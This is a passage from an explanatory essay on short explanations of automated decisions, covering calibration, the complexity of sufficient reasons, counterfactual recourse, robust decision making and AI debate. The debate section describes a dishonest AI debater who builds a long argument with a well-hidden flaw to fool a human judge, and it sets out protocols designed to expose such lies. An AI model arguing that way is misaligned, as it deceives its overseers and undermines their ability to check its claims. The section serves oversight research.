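In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan and colleagues introduced omniprediction, which lets one model serve users with different payoffs. Engineers normally train a prediction model to minimise one measure of loss, and someone with different payoffs may need a different model. An omnipredictor outputs a probability for each case, and each user chooses the action that would be best if that probability were correct. For every loss in a large family, the user does about as well as they would with the best rule from some comparison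 class, even if the rule's designer knew that user's losses in advance. Gopalan and colleagues show that a model has this property, for a broad family of losses, if its probabilities are accurate on average across many overlapping groups of cases.

A forecast of an event that either happens or doesn't needs only one number. A forecast over a thousand possible diagnoses needs 999, and these are harder to check than to report. The usual standard requires that, among all patients who receive the same forecast, the diagnoses occur in the forecast proportions. The data needed to meet this standard grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses.

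Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker standard than the usual one. Their standard, decision calibration, only requires a forecast to give correct expected losses to decision-makers who choose among a limited number of actions. The data needed then grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. If the standard covers every possible decision-maker, it becomes the usual one, and the data needed grows exponentially.

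This is encouraging for the proposal because the restriction is mild. Someone has to set a maximum number of options in advance, but doesn't have to name the decision. Guo and colleagues suggest a similar approach to explanations when the payoffs are uncertain, which is to define a class of decision problems and evaluate the explanation by its worst case within that class. But a calibrated forecast doesn't include the reasons for it. An authority given a well-calibrated forecast of 0.6 can apply any decision threshold and still not know which trials the figure rests on.

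### Searching for the shortest reason

Finding a short explanation may still require searching all the evidence. One forged trial among 10,000 is enough reason to refuse a treatment, and the authority can check it by looking at that trial alone. But the machine may have to read all 10,000 to find it. If it finds no forgery, the only sufficient reason for passing the treatment on this test is that all 10,000 trials are genuine.

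After the machine has read everything, it must still work out which findings make the shortest reason. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) analysed how hard this is for three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. In the table below, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Hard" means no fast method exists unless P = NP, in which case every problem whose solutions can be checked fast could also be solved fast. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

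| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Check whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Harder still |

A linear model adds up weighted facts, so a machine can list the facts that contribute most to the decision and stop when the rest could no longer outweigh them. For a decision tree, finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision is hard, which is surprising because people often choose trees for being easy to read. The facts along the path that a case follows through the tree always guarantee the decision, but some of them may not matter. For a neural network, a machine has to choose among all the possible sets of facts, and even checking whether one set guarantees the decision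 is hard.

Finding a reason that is only fairly short is also hard. A machine can delete facts until no more can be removed, but Blanc, Lange and Tan note that the result may contain all the facts but one when a single fact would have been enough. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied loose reasons, which hold with some chosen probability. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reason within a factor of n^0.99 of the shortest, where n is the number of facts. Listing every fact is always within a factor of n, so their result rules out nearly any useful guarantee. Estimating the probabilities by random sampling makes each set of facts easier to check, but it doesn't help with choosing the set. Blanc, Lange and Tan avoid this result because they allow their method to fail in some cases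 and compare its reasons with an average length for the whole rule instead of the shortest reason for each case.

More recent work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), finding the shortest reason for a neural network's decision remains hard even if the inputs left out of the reason are set to fixed baseline values rather than allowed to take any value. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) covers models that decide each case by the majority verdict of the most similar past cases. With three or more neighbours, it can be hard to check even whether the model gives every case the same answer, which would make the empty set a sufficient reason.

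An explanation can be found with fewer tests when each finding can push the decision only one way, as in a vote. A classic method starts with all the favourable findings and tries removing them one at a time. In the vote of 60 to 41, it tests 60 findings, discards nine and keeps 51. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that any method that explores in such small steps may need about n tests, even when a single finding determines the decision. The paper's method jumps between very different combinations of findings and needs a number of tests proportional to k⁸ log n, where k is the certificate complexity. If k is small and stays the same, a million findings need about twice as many tests as a thousand. For rules without this one-way property, the number of tests must grow exponentially with k.

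An explanation can also cover a machine's decisions in general instead of one at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare reasons for a single case with global reasons, which are sets of facts that usually fix the decision across all cases. With a fixed dataset, a fast method can find a global reason from which no fact can be removed, even for a neural network, and can find one whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest. Both tasks remain hard for a single case.

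The difference arises because adding a fact can make a reason for a single case less reliable, but can never do so for a global reason. If a brief lists 16 favourable findings, adding an unfavourable one makes a favourable majority less likely. A global reason would suit an authority that approves hundreds of treatments a year and wants to know what its software generally relies on, but it is much less useful to someone deciding about one treatment.

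### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A forged trial is easier to check than to find, so a reader could leave the search to someone with a motive to look hard. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a system in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. Each attacks the weakest part of the other's argument, then the weakest part of the defence, until the dispute is about something small enough for the judge to check directly.

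The majority vote shows how much reading this can save. Alice, one of the debaters, claims that 6,001 of 10,001 findings are in favour and writes a running tally beside them. If her total is wrong, at least one line of the tally is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. The judge then checks only one finding and the tally before and after it, whereas a sufficient reason would have required 5,001 findings.

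*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge needs to read. If Alice's argument is a computation of m elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂ m + 3 bits, most of which give the location of Bob's objection. That comes to 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. If all n findings can affect the answer, any protocol needs at least log₂ n bits, so the judge's reading can't be reduced much further.

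This is the shortest explanation available for a reader who doesn't trust the machine. It is an odd one, because the judge learns whether one step is right and infers the rest from the fact that a capable opponent chose to attack that step. If Bob accepts the whole tally, the judge may learn the correct decision but nothing about the treatment.

The result also assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can always find the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, which researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw but gives no clue to where it is. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to name a false step. To the judge, this looks just like an honest argument that an opponent has failed to refute.

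One way around the problem is to restrict what the debaters argue about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which Alice states the probability of each next step of an agreed computation, and the judge rules on the first probability that Bob disputes. Both debaters then need only a realistic amount of computing time. But this works only for a limited class of questions, because the debaters have to agree on the computation first.

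*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a more general reply. Alice, now the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Even if she has hidden a flaw so well that nobody can find it, she can't exploit Bob's ignorance of where it is. This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates do not change the verdict on the main claim.

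*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens its guarantees. In the 2025 version, honesty wins on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In the new version, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a sub-claim to examine at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

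In the vote, suppose Alice claims that 60 of 101 findings are in favour when the majority is really against. At most 50 can be in favour, so at least ten of her 60 are false, and Bob has at least a one-in-six chance of catching her each time he checks one at random. Seventeen checks would catch her about 95% of the time, and they would still be enough if she claimed 6,001 of 10,001. The number of checks needed depends on the percentage margin of the vote, not the number of findings, because it comes from how many non-overlapping groups of her findings could each flip the decision. Her 60 findings contain six such groups of ten.

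Sub-claims may need arguments of their own. If each claim rests on 101 others and the argument is three layers deep, the bottom layer has about a million claims. With the same margins at every layer, Bob has at least a 1 in 216 chance of catching a lie on each attempt, so about 650 attempts would expose it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time.

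Narrow margins can require much more checking. If Alice claims 51 of 101, a single false finding would overturn her conclusion, so Bob may have to check all 51. With 5,001 of 10,001, he may have to check all 5,001. Individual findings are pivotal in these cases, so a brief built from pivotal considerations would be longest when the decision is hardest to verify. Li and colleagues' protocol makes Alice lose when the margin is narrow. This protects the judge from fragile arguments, but it also means that she cannot defend a true conclusion if every argument for it is fragile.

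## Algorithms that state the smallest change that would reverse a decision

People who are refused a loan usually care more about what would have got them the money than about proof that the refusal was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies give a counterfactual explanation after every automated decision. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because they earn £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. The bank doesn't have to explain how its model works, which is useful if the model has millions of parameters.

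### Finding the smallest change

Their method looks for altered data x′ that solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the needed score, and the second penalises large changes. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the computer raises it until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people and adding up the results.

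*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose software approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000, and would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. If salaries typically vary by $20,000 and savings by $5,000, dividing each change by its typical variation gives a distance of 1.25 for salary and 1 for savings. The savings change is smaller, so the counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had $30,000 in savings.

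The search gets closer to this answer as λ increases. If we measure the gap in units of $25,000 and the extra savings t in units of $5,000, the formula becomes λ(1 − t)² + t. It is lowest at t = 1 − 1/(2λ), which gives extra savings of $2,500 when λ is 1, $4,750 when λ is 10 and $4,975 when λ is 100.

Adding up the changes favours short explanations, because the total is smallest when the whole change goes into the one feature that needs the least change to reverse the decision. If the formula added up squared changes instead, the answer would be about $9,760 more in salary and $3,050 more in savings.

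Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For five students, they listed the changes that would produce an average predicted grade. For three of them, only the exam score changed. For the other two, who were Black, both the exam score and race changed, which exposed a bias in the network. On diabetes data with eight features per patient, each of their three published examples changed one or two features.

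Such short explanations often describe cases that nobody has observed. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) searched 20 standard datasets for pairs of real cases that had different outcomes but differed in at most two features. In a dataset of 4,177 shellfish with ten features, 99.9% of the 15.6 million pairs differed in five or more features, probably partly because two animals rarely have exactly the same length or weight. Still, an algorithm that changes one feature and holds the other nine fixed often relies on the model's behaviour in regions where the model has little data.

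### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that the person could make. They look for the action a that solves:

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the changes open to this person. Age cannot change, education can only increase, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method gives each feature a list of permitted values, and an integer-programming solver (software that optimises over whole-number choices) finds the smallest overall change that gets the loan approved. To offer several options, the method rules out changing that same combination of features and solves again.

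For linear models, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the smallest feasible change that would reverse a decision, or to prove that none exists. For these models, the proof lets the health authority know that an empty list means no such change exists, not that the search missed one.

Ustun and colleagues found that ordinary choices in building a model can remove recourse. They trained several models of similar accuracy on data about 30,000 credit card customers. Some models gave everyone a way to get approved, while others left some people with none because those models relied on whether a person had ever defaulted. In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded everyone under 35. The typical young adult had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to get approved by that model, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone.

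*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) counts how often recourse exists on three lending datasets. The table shows what refused applicants would have to change under a linear model (logistic regression) and a model that combines many decision trees (XGBoost).

| Dataset and model | No change works | One feature is enough | Two or more must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, linear | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
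| Home equity loans, trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German credit, linear | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| German credit, trees | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, linear | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, trees | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

With a third type of model, the share with no recourse on the last dataset was only 0.2%, so this share depends heavily on the choice of model. These figures are also optimistic because the calculations allow changes that few people could make, though they exclude impossible ones, such as growing younger.

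American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and many list the features that contributed most to the score, but a decision may not hinge on those features. Cheon and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for ranking features, on the home equity data with the linear model. They found that 77% of SHAP's lists and 93% of LIME's contained no feature that would have reversed the refusal if changed alone. Even a perfect list would have failed for the 59% of these applicants who had no such feature.

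They propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, the share of permitted changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore scores two thirds, finding a guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0.

This score can reveal that going past the smallest change would lead to another refusal, which the smallest change alone may not show. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. A careful applicant told to get down to 66% might pay off more debt than required and be refused as a result.

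### Advice that ignores causes

These examples all treat each feature as if it could change alone, but someone who earns more will normally save more. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary. If the applicant's salary rises by $10,000, their savings then rise by $3,000, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The ordinary method required a $25,000 salary rise because it held savings fixed. On the scale used earlier, a $10,000 rise is a distance of 0.5, so it is half as demanding as saving another $5,000.

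The causal method first works out what is particular to the person, in this case that the applicant has $2,500 more than 30% of their salary. It then makes the proposed change and recalculates everything the change would affect, keeping the extra $2,500. Finally, it picks the smallest change that gets approval once these effects are included.

Advice that ignores causes can also make the outcome worse. Karimi and colleagues mention a team choosing a site for a rice paddy, where climbing 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1°C. Suppose a model adds one point to the predicted yield for every 100 metres of altitude and two points for every degree. The ordinary method would recommend moving 100 metres uphill to gain a point, but the cooler temperature there would take away two, so the predicted yield would fall by one point.

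For 50 refused applicants in the German credit data, following the ordinary advice would take on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice with a linear model, and 65% more with a decision tree. Under the ordinary advice, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the causal advice, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less. These differences are only as reliable as the causal model, because the researchers assumed which features affect which and estimated the effects from the data.

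Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. They also point out that someone checking their file for errors doesn't need a causal model, since a clerk who mistypes a salary doesn't change the savings. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) covers cases where people are unsure which features affect which.

Even with a correct causal model, someone has to connect its features to things people do. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that features often don't match real actions, and that connecting them requires subjective choices. Taking a better-paid job, for instance, raises a person's income but also resets their length of employment.

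### Many answers for one case

The vote of 60 findings to 41 has about 75 billion smallest counterfactuals, one for each way of choosing ten of the 60 favourable findings. Real models have ties as well. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) ran two methods on four cases from a breast cancer dataset. Both methods are guaranteed to find a smallest change, but in one case they changed different features and produced counterfactuals at exactly the same distance from the original.

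Most algorithms have no such guarantee, and they disagree more. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten of them to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying answers. One reason, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), is that developers build each algorithm to do well on particular measures. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), even one algorithm can produce many counterfactuals for the same person, so a bank can pick the one that suits it.

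*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes a way to generate a varied set of changes that would each reverse the decision, so that people can choose among them. This makes the explanation longer, but an applicant who can't save more, for example, may be able to find a guarantor instead.

For the health authority, the most likely way to be wrong matters more than the one involving the fewest facts. Suppose its decision to adopt would be a mistake if one trial was forged, or if two other trials both miscounted recoveries. Suppose also that the forgery has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the miscounts are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, so the chance of both is 1 in 100. The smallest counterfactual is the forgery, because it involves only one fact, but the two miscounts are ten times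 as likely.

### When the model changes

An applicant may need months to follow the advice, and the bank may update its model in the meantime. In the loan example, an extra $5,000 in savings brings the applicant exactly to the threshold. If the bank then raises the threshold to $226,000, it will refuse them again because their savings are $200 short.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) proves that if updates to a model move its decision boundary by small random amounts, advice that requires a smaller change is more likely to fail. Algorithms that look for the smallest change therefore tend to choose the advice most likely to fail.

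*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) measures how often counterfactuals still work after the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba applied eight methods to neural networks trained on four datasets, then tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network. On breast cancer data, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in 96% of tests after small changes to the network's parameters, but in only 50% after retraining on the same data with the same settings and a different random starting point.

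Across the four datasets, this kind of retraining changed fewer than 5% of the networks' predictions on ordinary test cases. The advice fails much more often because it puts people next to the decision boundary, where two equally good networks are most likely to disagree. Half of these counterfactuals depend on a random number, which is a serious problem if someone is going to spend a year acting on one.

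Advice that stays valid when the model changes usually requires larger changes from the person. The most robust method, RobX, produced counterfactuals that remained valid at least 99.4% of the time for every dataset and type of model change. In its stricter setting, it also required the largest changes of any method. Mathematical guarantees offered limited protection. One method with a guarantee for small parameter changes produced counterfactuals that remained valid after 94% of such changes on the breast cancer data, but after only 11% of retrainings from a new starting point.

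*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that these methods place the whole burden on the applicant, who has to do more than the current model requires in case the bank changes it, and proposes that the developer share that burden. A bank that can choose among several equally accurate models could choose one that approves applicants who followed its earlier advice. It could also promise to approve anyone who did what it asked, which needs no new algorithm.

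### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can state a counterfactual explanation in words, without a separate search. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could do this correctly. In one task, a model judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, based on its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers had each model judge every possible case in three such datasets, which gave them the model's exact decision boundary. They then asked the model what change would have reversed each judgement, and checked its answer by giving it the altered case in a new conversation.

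When the researchers asked for any change that would work, the models usually gave one, but it was much too large. OpenAI's o3 gave a working change every time. On the house data, its changes overshot the smallest one by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it picked the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's decision changes.

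When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models' answers were exactly right 15% of the time, and no model got above 32% on any task. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, though the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage.

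The machine could test its counterfactuals by rerunning itself on each altered case, which would catch every change that fails to reverse the decision. Finding the smallest change is harder. The researchers could check every case in the house data because there were only 1,600 possible cases, but nobody can try every possible edit to a hospital record.

### The boundary and the right decision

A counterfactual explanation describes where a model changes its answer, and the model may be wrong. Wachter and colleagues say that such statements describe only beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", and give the example of trusting someone because they are a Capricorn. In one of Ustun and colleagues' tests, the advice for a 28-year-old with no payments 60 to 89 days late included having one. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 for whom the only change in income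 that would secure a loan was a drop of at least $581.

This advice is absurd but correct for the applicant, because the model makes the decision. It also shows anyone checking the model that it rewards late payment, which no sensible lender wants. But a counterfactual can look reasonable even when the model is flawed. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

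The health authority is in a different position because it makes the decision itself. It needs to know which facts would make adopting the treatment a mistake. If its machine would have recommended against the treatment had the trial report been ten pages shorter, that is an alarming fact about the machine, but it doesn't help the authority judge the treatment.

Guo and colleagues measured how much counterfactuals help a doctor decide whether to order a biopsy, using hospital data on patients with chest X-rays. The counterfactual was the most similar patient for whom the model predicted the opposite. An ideal reasoner with all the patient data would do about 25% better than one with none. With only the counterfactual, it would gain much less, though more than with SHAP or LIME. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that the public does not generally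 prefer explanations that contrast a decision with an alternative.

Counterfactuals are designed to be short. In eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model that Cheon and colleagues tested, most of the refused applicants who had any recourse needed to change only one feature. But those datasets had at most 43 features, so they can't show whether explanations would stay short for a machine with thousands of findings. The majority vote shows that explanations are sometimes long.

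A machine advising the authority could search for facts about the treatment instead of quirks in its own scoring, but it would still have to account for how those facts are connected. Any one of the authority's three good trials would justify adopting the treatment. If the machine treated the trials as independent, it would find that all three would have to be wrong before the authority should change its mind. But if the same team ran all three, discovering that the team had forged one might be enough.

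## Searching simulated futures for the conditions under which a plan fails

The health authority has so far worked with agreed probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts may dispute them, and then nobody can calculate the value of information, because it is an average weighted by those probabilities.

Even a small disagreement about probabilities can change what belongs in a brief. Checking the main trial's count was worth more to the authority than checking its patients, because the authority was less sure of the count (0.75 against 0.8). An expert who swaps the two probabilities still gets 0.6 overall and recommends adopting, but would tell the authority to check the patients first.

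The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes a larger dispute of this kind on the Colorado River, where the bureau runs the main dams for the American government. Its analysts can simulate the river many times to estimate how often Lake Powell falls too low to generate electricity. But the result depends heavily on the river flows they assume, and scientists have no agreed way to estimate how likely the drier flows are. Officials may overlook a real danger if the analysts assume too much water, or impose expensive and unnecessary cuts if they assume too little.

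### Starting from a plan

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed doing the analysis in reverse. Lempert and three colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), with pollution control over the twenty-first century as their example. Analysts usually forecast the future and then recommend whatever suits the forecast. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, divide the work into four steps:

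1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it does not.
4. They compare ways of fixing those weaknesses and what each would sacrifice. Then they revise the plan and test it again, until the decision-makers settle on one.

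The model has to show correctly what would follow from each set of assumptions, but it doesn't have to forecast which future will happen. Analysts can use the results to work out what someone would have to believe to choose one plan over another, which is very close to telling people what their decision hinges on.

A robust plan does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, and there are several ways to measure this. One rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The health authority would then keep the old treatment, because the worst result of keeping it is 0, while the worst result of adopting the new one is minus 50. Another rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for that future. Adopting can cause a regret of at most 50, while keeping can cause a regret of 100,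 so by this rule the authority should adopt. The decision therefore depends on which rule the authority uses, though neither rule uses probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and the regret rule as less so.

Analysts usually bring back probabilities at the end, but rough ones may be enough. Experts whose estimates for the treatment range from 0.4 to 0.9 can all vote to adopt it, because every estimate is above one third. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls this approach "agree on decisions" and contrasts it with "predict then act".

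### Drawing a box around the failures

The third step is scenario discovery. Suppose a town gets its water from a river and a canal. By 2050 each might supply any whole number of units from 1 to 10, which makes 100 possible futures. The town needs 7 units in total, so if it builds nothing, it runs short in the 15 futures where the total supply is 6 or less.

The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every simulated future. It tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a small part of the box.

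In the town's case, ten cuts can remove every future in which either source supplies more than 5 units, without removing any in which the plan fails. Further cuts remove some failures, but failures make up a larger share of the futures left in the box. The table shows three of the boxes these cuts produce.

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
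| River and canal each supply at most 5 | 25 | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| River and canal each supply at most 4 | 16 | 13 | 87% | 81% |
| River and canal each supply at most 3 | 9 | 9 | 60% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. The middle box has a coverage of 13 out of 15 and a density of 13 out of 16. Analysts also want interpretability, meaning few enough boxes and conditions for a person to understand. It has no formula, and *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, describes it as "highly subjective".

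If a box has a density of 100%, its conditions are sufficient for the plan to fail. The box in the table has that density but contains only nine of the 15 failures, so analysts also need to measure coverage, the share of all failures that a box contains.

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a study of renewable-energy policy. Their data has 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and the policy did badly in 89 of the runs. The EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a free software package, works through the same data. The purest box that PRIM found contained 45 runs, all failures, but it needed conditions on six inputs and covered only 51% of the failures. A simpler box had three conditions: biomass is scarce, the backstop price of biomass is high, and people hardly reduce their energy use when prices rise. Of its 95 runs, 68 were failures,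 which gave it a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%.

That box originally had a fourth condition, on the cost of fuel from plant fibre. The condition appeared in nine out of ten repeats on resampled data, but a statistical test could not rule out chance, so the guide dropped it. Dropping it lowered the density from 77% to 72% and barely changed the coverage.

The other 21 failures were spread among 787 runs, and PRIM found no second box that met the required standard. So nearly a quarter of the failures had no short explanation of this kind.

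### Water and insurance

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND simulated the plan in 200 futures that varied in six uncertain inputs. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

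Lempert and colleagues report that the high costs arose when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened, so an analyst who started from the original forecast and varied one input at a time would have found little wrong with it. Varying all the inputs at once solves this problem, which is the same one that arises with two bad trial reports that matter only together.

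RAND then compared six alternatives. One kept the same near-term actions but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and respond if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut high-cost futures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, which left 25. Adding every near-term improvement would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

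Most of the benefit came from deciding in advance to check again every five years. A brief limited to findings that change what the agency does today would omit this advice, because the near-term actions are the same with or without the check. The proposal needs to cover plans as well as immediate choices, so that a machine's brief also includes what people should monitor.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance found that an official conclusion depended on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money. RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Congressional Budget Office and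 the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay for none of the uninsured losses. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant contribution to the debate, though they are describing RAND's own work.

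The Bureau of Reclamation recently used PRIM on a much larger decision, how to run the Colorado River's two main reservoirs after the existing rules expire in 2026. It tested each alternative in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It used PRIM to identify which of 15 measures of river flow best predicted failure. For example, under the Supply Driven alternative, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The lowest ten-year average on record is 11.8 million, from 2012 to 2021. Readers can use those two numbers to judge the plan without agreeing on any probability.

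| Study | Uncertain inputs | Simulated futures | Conditions in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland Empire water plan | 6 | 200 | 3 |
| Renewable energy | 9 | 882 | 3 |
| Terrorism insurance | 17 | Thousands | 2 |
| Colorado River, Lake Powell example | 15 measures of flow | 1,200 | 1 |

These explanations are short, and running the models more times would probably not lengthen them much, because extra runs only fill in the same ranges of the same inputs. A machine that keeps discovering new considerations is adding inputs, and none of these studies had more than 17. The explanations are also short partly because of choices the analysts made. Reclamation applied PRIM to one measure at a time to keep the results easy to interpret, so each of its explanations could have at most one condition.

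Lempert and colleagues say that the Inland Empire analysis helped build consensus, even among people who doubted climate change. Such analysis was not enough on the Colorado River, where the seven states failed to agree after four years of talks. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) reports this failure and warns that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. Without an agreement, the government adopted a ten-year framework under which it will normally set the rules two years at a time, according to the Bureau's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The Water Resources Research Center's *Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS* reports that Arizona's water department found parts of the framework unacceptable, including cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year for the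 lower states. The states may well agree on how much drought each plan can survive and still disagree about who should go without water.

### Scenarios against forecasts

Few experiments have tested whether this way of presenting uncertainty improves decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Their software presented the uncertainty to some participants as scenarios and to others as forecasts. The task was hard because, according to *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017), only a quarter of the options came close to the best available trade-offs between the goals, and only 5% held up in the worst cases.

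Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group picked robust strategies significantly more often. The researchers attribute this largely to the group's greater attention to the worst futures.

This is good evidence that the format of an explanation affects what people choose, but weaker evidence that it helps them choose better, because that depends on how much weight the worst futures deserve. Someone who trusts the forecasts may sensibly accept a small risk of a bad outcome in exchange for larger catches in most years, although the Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, equates picking the successful adaptive strategy with making the "right" decision. The experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, so it can't show whether scenarios found by an algorithm are better than scenarios that experts invent.

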